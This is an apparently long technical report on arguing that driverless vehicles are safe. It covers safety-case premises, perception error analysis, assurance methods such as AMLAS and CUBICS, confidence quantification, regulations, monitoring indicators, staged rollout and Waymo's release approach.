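The service could stage surprises on a closed track. If it staged about 21,000 and none would have killed anyone, it could be 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 4,600 such surprises would be fatal. But that result applies only to the surprises its engineers thought of, in the proportions they chose. Extending it to surprises they didn't think of requires the same premise.

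The safety case should therefore record the premise as an open gap, in a form that somebody can challenge:

- Premise: at most 1 in 4,600 unfamiliar situations in city B leads to a fatal crash.
- Reasons for believing it: the staged surprises, low speeds, and a separate system that stops the car when its sensors disagree.
- Confidence from testing: none.
- Effect if it is wrong: the survey allows up to 4.6 unfamiliar situations per million miles. If 1 in 100 were fatal, they could add 4.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than four times the whole budget.
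- Limit on the harm: the service will review the premise after its first million miles in city B. Even at 1 in 100, the expected number of such crashes by then is below 0.05.
- Evidence against it: any unfamiliar situation in which the car neither slowed down nor stopped.
- Owner: a named person who has accepted the premise and can suspend the service.

The top-level claim then holds with the stated confidence only if this premise and the others in the table are true, so it needs to include that condition.

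### From missed frames to crashes

Sub-claims 1 and 2 rely on driving the whole vehicle. To use tests of the perception system instead, engineers need an argument that links its errors to crashes. Salay and colleagues provide a template for one. For each dangerous situation and the error sequences that would cause a crash in it, engineers put a limit on three quantities:

crash rate ≤ how often the situation occurs × how often those errors occur in it × how often the errors lead to a crash

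The results for all situations, plus an allowance for situations nobody identified, have to fit within the part of the risk budget set aside for perception. To estimate that allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% helps estimate the allowance only if automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers do, which isn't obvious.

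The worked example covers one situation, a stopped car ahead, and one detector, PointPillars, which finds objects in lidar data. The test data came from clear summer days in a small German city, with a top speed of 40 km/h.

1. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, the vehicle hits the stopped car if it interrupts its braking for 0.48 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is five frames.
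2. The tracking software remembers a car until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for chance at the 99% level raised these to 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is then at most 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones.
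5. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving, so the average is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 meters, which gives one crash per 3,100 miles, or about 320 per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a limit this high couldn't support a safety claim.

The calculation does show that crowded scenes are the ones to examine next. They account for 89% of the limit because there were only 67 frames of them, even though the detector did slightly better in them. Ten times as many frames, with the same miss rate, would have cut the limit by a factor of more than eight. The small sample also causes an error that makes the calculated limit too low. The formula for the 99% allowance is unreliable with only three misses, and an exact calculation gives about 15% instead of 11%, which makes the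 final limit roughly 16 times higher.

The weakest premise is that the detector's misses are independent of one another. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, the crash rate from those cars alone could be ten times the calculated limit.

The structure helps with sub-claim 4 because engineers who retrain the detector only have to measure its miss rates again and recalculate the rest of the argument from them. They can also reuse the test frames if they haven't tuned the detector to them. Snow would require more work, because the detector's miss rates would change and longer braking distances would leave room for fewer misses.

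### Burton's causal model and levels of uncertainty

An argument about unseen situations is easier to defend if it gives some explanation of why learned systems fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure back through a chain of causes. For example, a network trained on data without snow might never learn to recognise snow-covered cars. When one is parked in the vehicle's lane, the network could then classify the lane as empty. This error becomes a failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with radar, don't catch it.

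Engineers can break this chain before release by using better data or a different network, or in operation by catching the error. They need separate evidence for each measure. Burton doesn't expect direct measurement of the failure rate to be enough by itself, because tests can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Burton states the safety requirement as a contract. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees. No realistic learned system always manages this, so the requirement becomes:

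share of inputs that meet the assumptions and get a guaranteed output / share of inputs that meet the assumptions ≥ acceptance threshold

Both shares depend on the operational profile, but in practice engineers give every test input equal weight and hope that the test set resembles what the vehicle will encounter on the road.

Failures outside the assumptions don't count in this formula. If one assumption is that there is no snow, a detector that detects nothing in snow can still pass. The safety case therefore needs a further argument that the assumptions hold in service, which Burton mentions but doesn't develop.

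In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Benjamin Herd ask how far the estimated failure rate may be from the real one. They call the difference the assurance gap, and sort the doubts behind it into four levels, adapted from work by the economist Sheila Dow. The examples here are from city B:

| Level | Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether another driver runs a red light today |
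| 2 | A limited sample | How far the true rate on dry roads may be above the observed one |
| 3 | Evidence that may be incomplete or irrelevant | Whether city A's dry roads are like city B's |
| 4 | A problem whose structure nobody fully knows | Which kinds of situation are missing from every list |

More miles in city A reduce only the doubt at level 2. That doubt is the easiest to express as a number, so a safety case can look precise even though its largest doubts are at levels 3 and 4.

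Burton and Herd apply the scheme to a network that recognises pedestrians. One weak point is that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, which puts the doubt at level 4. Their first remedy is to change the task so that the vehicle has to detect every obstacle, human or not, and the argument no longer depends on the definition. Excluding snow from the ODD would similarly change the task for city B, but the argument would then need a new sub-claim about predicting the weather.

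They also consider having the vehicle detect inputs unlike its training data. Such a detector could support sub-claim 3, but its effectiveness is hard to measure because unfamiliar inputs are rare and engineers first have to define what counts as familiar.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a more recent paper written for a 2026 symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for ways to bring these arguments up to the standard of conventional safety-critical systems. They suggest extensions to existing methods that together "may go some way to reducing these gaps". This modest hope seems about right for doubts at levels 3 and 4.

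### AMLAS and the stop sign

Engineers still need a procedure for producing the evidence as they build the system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the University of York, called AMLAS. Its six stages are defining the learned component's role in the vehicle, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has a template setting out the claims to make, the context they depend on and the evidence they need.

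Their worked example is a camera system that detects stop signs. It starts with three requirements for the component:

- It detects any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 meters.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position.

These numbers come from an analysis of how many signs the vehicle will pass, how many detections it needs to respond, and how much distance it needs to stop. They are only illustrative, and they depend on the rest of the vehicle. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm every ten seconds, so later stages have to filter out nearly all of them. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while never detecting one sign in 20. Salay and colleagues' analysis of error sequences would reveal that problem.

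The second stage turns these requirements into one that engineers can measure on a model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed objects, false alarms and poorly placed boxes. The model has to reach 0.90 across different levels of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and obstruction. The listed levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data have to include every one that can occur. If all of them can occur, showing a miss rate of at most 5% in each, at 95% confidence, would take about 102,000 images with no misses.

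Using one score for three requirements is convenient but risky, because fewer false alarms can offset missed signs in the score. Paterson and colleagues say engineers must show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

The data stage is the closest to the problem of city A and city B. In the example, the vehicle will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove images of signs that don't exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. They are still assuming that German streets are similar enough to British ones, and that synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does. AMLAS requires the engineers to write down why they consider the data sufficient, so a reviewer can at least find these assumptions and object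 to them.

Verification uses separate data that the development team doesn't see and that includes deliberately difficult cases. At deployment, engineers compare the vehicle's hardware and software with the assumptions they logged during development. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely. The deployed network therefore differs slightly from the tested one, so the engineers have to repeat the tests on the car's computer. A check like the one in sub-claim 4 should catch changes like this.

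Researchers, including Hawkins, have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that systems built with it fail less often. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works.

### CUBICS: a separate record for each situation

Once engineers have test results, they have to decide how to combine them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to the common practice of pooling everything into one failure rate, which can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate record for each. After n observations in a situation, it calculates:

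belief = successes / (n + 2)

disbelief = failures / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

The three always add up to 1. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the success rate the engineers assumed before they had any data. If the system can't determine which situation it is in, it divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For instance, a failure that is 80% likely to have happened in rain adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

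Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates came close to the true values after 5,000 observations. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and recorded how many of the pedestrians in its validation images the detector found:

| Conditions | Pedestrians | Detected | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
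|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the problem in fog. Combining the separate records, weighted by how often each situation occurs, gives the same 65.3% but with 21 times the uncertainty.

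Herd and colleagues conclude that the detector needs more testing in fog at dawn and dusk, or that the vehicle should stay off the road in those conditions. The result is stronger than they suggest. If the 22 pedestrians are independent cases, a 95% range for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear weather. The cases may not be independent, though, since several pedestrians can appear in one image.

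With so few cases, the starting assumption affects the estimate. Changing the assumed success rate from 10% to 90% raises the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3% but hardly changes the one for clear days. Labelling errors also have a larger effect when there are few cases. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog, and even a few wrong labels had a visible effect.

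For the service in city A, CUBICS would show an uncertainty of 1 for snow, which displays the gap clearly. The overall estimate would then depend on a guess about snow. If the service assumed that success and failure in a snowy mile were equally likely, snow alone would add one failure per 2,000 miles in city B. The method works only if somebody has put snow on the list, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure does not account for situations nobody has met or thought of.

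The uncertainty score also depends only on the number of observations, so it measures doubt at level 2. Ten thousand outdated or irrelevant images reduce it as much as ten thousand good ones. The detection rate counts every missed pedestrian equally, whether close to the car or far away, so it still needs a linking argument before it can support a claim about crashes.

### Should confidence in an argument have a number?

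CUBICS covers one component, but some researchers want to calculate confidence in the top-level claim of a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines a claim that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks, points out that readers of a safety case often can't tell how much confidence it deserves. Quantifying confidence would also help engineers decide which sub-claim to work on first.

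Rushby (2017) gives another reason. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D software, whose functions are much less critical. The shorter list presumably gives less confidence, but nobody can say how much less without some way to measure confidence.

The main criticism came from Graydon and Holloway (2016) at NASA, who reviewed the proposed methods (12 by Rushby's count) in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

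A calculation shows why a plausible answer isn't enough. Suppose a safety case has 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true, and engineers are 99% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the whole case is 37%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anywhere from zero to 99%. Quoting any one of these figures without its assumption would be false precision. With five sub-claims, the range is only 95% to 99%, so the problem is much smaller in a short argument, provided the 99% figures are sound.

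Supporters have answers to some of these criticisms. Bloomfield (2024) recommends a "conservative sum of doubts", which is the rule used above for city B, and says the numbers are for exploring trade-offs, not delivering a verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes an example in which random tests support a claim about a system's failure rate with a stated confidence. The argument that the test procedure is sound appears in a separate part of the case, so a large number of tests can't hide a bad procedure.

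*Certus* (2025) replaces exact numbers with terms such as "high" or "very low" confidence, and combines them using fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. If the confidence levels come from judgement, words are a more honest way to express them because they imply less precision. But someone still has to choose the rules for combining the terms, and Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence also applies to those rules.

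The critics are right to object to a single score for a whole safety case, at least until someone tests the methods on systems whose later failures are known. Their objection is much weaker for a number that comes from a sample and is reported with its assumptions. For city B, the service could report 96% confidence in the four results that rest on sampling: the dry miles, the snowy miles, the survey and the audit of the crash log. It would list the premises and sub-claim 4 next to that figure without giving them a number.

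## What standards and regulators accept, and what monitoring adds

A regulator reviewing the safety case for city B would have no international standard for how much doubt is acceptable. The main standards for automated driving cover how to look for hazards and how to argue from the results, but they leave the developer to set the numbers.

### Five standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian in fog. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They fix or exclude the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones by methods such as random road driving. The developer also chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate, and derives a test target from it.

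Suppose the criterion is one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The target is then 300 million miles without a fatal crash at 95% confidence, or 100 million at 63% confidence. The developer can choose either level if it can justify the choice. Random driving reveals unknown hazards only where the cars drive, so driving in city A would never have revealed snow as a hazard.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes scenario testing for limited-access highways, which checks whether the vehicle avoids the foreseeable crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and validation of the whole driving system. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write,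 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but no minimum mileage.

| Standard | What it mainly sets | Failure rates | Unknown situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A process | Developer chooses a criterion and a test target | Search for them and assess the remaining risk |
| ISO 34502 | A process | Comparison with a careful driver, scenario by scenario | Not covered unless foreseeable |
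| ISO/PAS 8800 | A process and an argument for AI components | Developer sets and defends targets | Argue that the data and tests are sufficient |
| ISO/TS 5083 | A process and an argument for the driving system | Developer sets and defends targets | Validate before release, monitor afterward |
| UL 4600 | An argument | Developer defends any number it uses | Record surprises and revise the argument |

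Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat compliance with such standards as a basis for predicting that a vehicle will be safe, because crash data can't show this early on. That is reasonable, but the prediction is a form of prior confidence. Quantifying that confidence would require counting how many compliant systems later turned out to be safe, and there are too few driverless fleets for that.

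### What the approval rules require

| Rules | Safety case required? | Who reviews it | New evidence for a new area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes | National approval authority | Probably, if the area differs from what the case covers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, as a documented safety argument | Approval authority or its technical service | Yes, if the ODD changes |
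| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Details left to later rules | Government, when it authorises the vehicle | Probably, since authorisation is for stated locations and circumstances |
| California | Yes, under rules proposed in 2025 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Needs the department's approval |
| US federal rules | No | Nobody before sale | No |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved two texts, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One, Regulation No. 185, is for the EU, Japan, South Korea and other places that approve vehicles before sale, and binds those that apply it. The other is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A United Nations notice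 (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with strict pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that proposed guidance would let manufacturers apply the careful-driver standard in several ways, without presuming that any one of them is better.

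Nobody has measured this driver's crash rate. Waymo says public data aren't enough to calculate a rate even for sober drivers. If careful drivers had half the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, showing that an automated vehicle matches them would take 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

One draft of the UN guidance also set a condition for a safety case to remain valid in different surroundings: "no new behaviours or traffic flows". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to add traffic density and new types of moving object. None of these covers snow, so a reviewer of the case for city B would have to rely on the ODD's description of weather.

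The EU already has approval rules for vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for automated parking. They are set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since been amended. Under the original text, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and must state the uncertainty of its results. The authority then spot-checks the safety argument and audits the manufacturer. Member states can still regulate how the vehicles operate on their roads.

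A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At 25 miles per hour, this criterion equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that vehicles meet it would take 750 million miles without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be far too few even if nobody had died.

The regulation is more definite about particular maneuvers. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is above:

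minimum time = v/(2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in meters per second, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking, and 0.25 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. At a difference of 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.64 seconds. The 2022 text applies this minimum in all weather, but a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² in snow would need 3.0 seconds. Its manufacturer would have to exclude such snow from the ODD or justify a different limit.

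Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In July 2026, the government still had to write much of the detail (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*).

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. Its 2025 proposal added requirements for a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles per stage for light vehicles. With no crashes in those miles, the upper confidence limit on the crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 18 times the national rate of crashed vehicles. The mileage minimum can screen out very poor systems, but nearly all the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

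In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule sets a safety standard for the driving system itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. Other federal work would adapt existing equipment standards to driverless vehicles. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) notes that approval before sale depends on test records and dossiers, whereas self-certification depends on what companies report afterward. Federal oversight therefore relies heavily on crash reporting.

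### Indicators tied to the argument

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, chosen so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim or premise in the safety case. Some indicators count crashes and injuries, and others count warning signs such as near-misses. For city B, the service could use these:

| Premise | Indicator | Threshold for a review |
|---|---|---|
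| Snow makes up 0.1% of miles | Share of the year's miles driven in snow | More than 0.1% |
| At most 4.6 unfamiliar situations per million miles | Number in the first million miles | 11 |
| The car slows or stops in unfamiliar situations | Times it did neither | 1 |
| The cars in service match those tested | Cars with different software or sensors | 1 |
| The log includes at least 99% of crashes | Crashes missing from the log, out of 100 in police files | 5 |

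The threshold of 11 allows for chance. The count reaches 11 less than 1% of the time if the true rate is 4.6 per million miles, and 99% of the time if it is 20. At a rate of seven, there is only about a 10% chance of an alarm in the first million miles, so the absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the premise.

The count also leaves out unfamiliar situations that the software misclassifies as familiar. People would have to review a random sample of recordings to find those. Each record needs to include the software version, which the EU regulation already requires, so that the results are usable after an update.

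An indicator helps only if somebody has to act on it. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding leading indicators to the UN rules and requiring that findings feed into corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would avoid the need for a new approval for each model update. That would save authorities much work, but a well-run update process can still produce a worse model, which monitoring would have to catch.

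### How much sooner minor events give a warning

Suppose an update doubles the rate of some event. Over a distance in which the old rate would have produced ten events on average, an alarm that goes off at 16 events has a less than 5% chance of going off if the rate hasn't changed, and an 84% chance if it has doubled. The table shows how long a fleet driving four million miles a week would take to cover that distance for each type of event. The rates for serious and injury crashes are Waymo's, and the others are assumed.

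| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles for ten expected events | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 0.01 | 1 billion | 4.8 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 900 million | 4.3 years |
| Injury crash | 0.67 | 15 million | 26 days |
| Hard braking to avoid a collision | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25 minutes |

Hard braking comes in clusters, for example in heavy traffic, so in practice the service would need more than 25 minutes. It would still get an answer years sooner than it could from fatal crashes.

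That answer concerns hard braking, though. To treat hard braking as a warning about deaths, the service has to show that the two rise and fall together. Human crash data are a poor guide to this. Waymo's published figures imply about 18 injury crashes for every serious one among human drivers, but 61 for its own cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes, but there were only three. For another vehicle, the human ratio could underestimate serious crashes.

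Suppose a fleet has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, one of them fatal. An update reduces the nonfatal crashes by a fifth but also makes the cars fail to detect a pedestrian once every 50 million miles, killing the pedestrian each time. Injury crashes per 100 million miles fall from 67 to about 56, but fatal crashes rise from one to three. Someone who tracked only the total would conclude that the update had made the cars safer.

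The ratio also depends on speed. In the model by Popov and colleagues, serious accidents happen only above 15 meters per second, or about 34 miles per hour. This is a simplification, but it shows why counting minor crashes on slow streets may be of little use for judging a fleet that has just started using faster roads.

Near-misses have a similar problem. The European Commission tested two indicators on recordings of human drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. But if there are 100,000 normal stretches for each crash, on average about 11,700 of them will look more dangerous than the crash. The indicator can show a change across a fleet, but it can't identify individual near-misses.

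Koopman and Widen also doubt how well minor crashes can predict deaths, even with Waymo's elaborate method, because one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. To establish that minor crashes predict serious ones for automated vehicles, researchers would have to compare the two across many releases and cities, and three serious crashes are far too few for that.

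### Detecting snow and stopping

Monitoring also happens inside the car. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to recognise when it is leaving its ODD, for example because of rain, snow, fog or poor light, and to stop safely. The service in city A could therefore exclude snow from its ODD and rely on a detector to recognise it.

Snow makes up one mile in 1,000 in city B. If the detector misses 1% of snowy miles, the cars will still drive one mile in 100,000 in snow. With no evidence about how the cars drive in snow, the upper limit on its contribution to fatal crashes falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per mile. To reach 10⁻⁸ by detection alone, the detector could miss at most one snowy mile in 100,000. Showing that takes 300,000 snowy miles without a miss, the same number needed to show that the car can drive in snow. The advantage of testing the detector is that a person can drive while it runs in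 the background.

Combining the two kinds of evidence takes far fewer miles. About 300 snowy miles without a missed detection would limit misses to 1%, and 3,000 miles of automated driving in snow without a fatal crash would limit such crashes to one per 1,000 snowy miles. Multiplying these two limits by snow's share of all miles gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per mile. But this assumes that the car drives no worse in snow it fails to detect than in other snow. The assumption fails if slush on a camera hides both the snow and a pedestrian.

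False alarms also create risks, because each unnecessary stop could block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash. One such stop every 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week for a fleet of Waymo's size.

### Staged expansion

A company can limit the harm from a wrong premise by starting with few cars and adding more only while the results stay good. Confidence bootstrapping is one way to calculate how fast to add them. The company also needs to set stopping rules in advance, because once it has just opened in a city, it has strong reasons to explain away bad results.

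Suppose the service plans a first stage of one million miles in city B and will stop at the fourth injury crash. If its cars have Waymo's injury rate, the chance that bad luck will stop the stage early is less than 1%. If they crash ten times as often as human drivers at every level of severity, the fourth injury crash will come after about 105,000 miles on average. The expected number of fatal crashes by then is only about 0.01.

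If the cars have Waymo's injury rate but ten times the human death rate, the stopping rule probably won't help. The chance of a fatal crash during the first stage is about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that the service will move to a larger stage without anyone noticing the problem. The small size of the first stage still limits the harm, but its good result would be misleading.

Frequent checks require stricter thresholds. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the threshold for an indicator with ten expected events a week must rise from 16 to 22. At that threshold, the chance of detecting a doubling of the event rate is only 36% in any one week, but 83% within four weeks.

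The thresholds also have to suit the roads. Koopman and Widen report that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ by about a factor of five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A fleet that expands to more dangerous roads could have more crashes without driving any worse, while a move to safer roads could make a decline in its driving harder to detect.

Some failures affect the whole fleet at once. Koopman and Widen's examples are a power cut that disables traffic signals and an overloaded mobile network. A staged plan therefore needs to limit how many cars depend on the same network and how many receive a new release before the company has results from the first few.

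### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

According to its papers, Waymo weighs many kinds of evidence when deciding whether to approve a release, and there is no single crash rate that a release must beat. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out twelve approval criteria, including predicted collision risk, compliance with road rules, and behavior around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo teams assess the evidence for each criterion, and senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

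Waymo tests collision avoidance by comparing its software in simulation with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, a more demanding benchmark than the average person. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the simulated vehicle had to respond to another driver's mistake, Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model driver avoided 62.5%. But the test covers only crashes that people have had, and an automated vehicle may fail in situations that give people no trouble.

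Waymo has also predicted collisions from drives with a human supervisor. When the supervisor took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise and how other road users might have responded. In a 2020 paper on 6.1 million miles of such driving around Phoenix, Waymo counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which occurred only in simulation. The count also covered a small number of driverless miles.

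None was likely to have caused a life-threatening injury. That is encouraging, but 6.1 million miles without a severe crash gives an upper limit of 49 severe crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice Waymo's current human benchmark for serious crashes. The decision to open to the public in Phoenix that year must therefore have depended heavily on the other evidence and on judgment.

In a new city, Waymo usually starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then sends cars out empty, then carries employees, and finally opens to the public. Each step adds evidence from local streets while few people are exposed. The papers explain the method well enough for another company to copy it, but they leave out the thresholds and the results for each release. An outsider can check how the cars performed afterward, but not whether the evidence was good enough when Waymo approved them.

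### Release or wait

Releasing automated vehicles before the evidence is complete exposes people to an unmeasured risk, and pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to it. Koopman and Widen object to justifying this with a prediction that total deaths will fall. They point to a death during testing in 2018, which came long before one would be expected at human drivers' death rates. They also argue that early release puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, which many people would consider unfair even if total deaths fell.

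The usual reply is that delaying their release also leads to deaths if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) makes this argument by comparing the release of vehicles when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. But the comparison assumes that a 10% improvement can be detected, and showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving.

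The decision therefore depends on how likely the vehicles are to be safer, and on how much worse they could be if they aren't. Suppose they will either halve the death rate or double it. Releasing them would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of halving it is more than two in three.

The number of deaths that a change in the death rate would prevent or add also depends on the size of the fleet. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers covering the distance that Waymo's fleet drives in a year would cause about 2.5 deaths. Halving the rate would prevent about one death a year, and doubling it would add two or three. If automated vehicles did a tenth of all American driving, halving the rate would prevent about 1,800 deaths a year, and doubling it would add about 3,600.

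Supporters of early release can answer that delaying the start by a year may also delay the large fleet by a year, so the number of lives lost by waiting is closer to 1,800 than to one. This is a good argument for letting a small fleet start on modest evidence, but a much weaker one for letting that fleet grow quickly, because by then the company can collect evidence from its own service and a mistake would do far more harm.

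Koopman and Widen wrote when robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. Waymo's record since then largely answers the objection for injuries on the surface streets it already serves, but not for deaths, freeways, or a company that is just starting.
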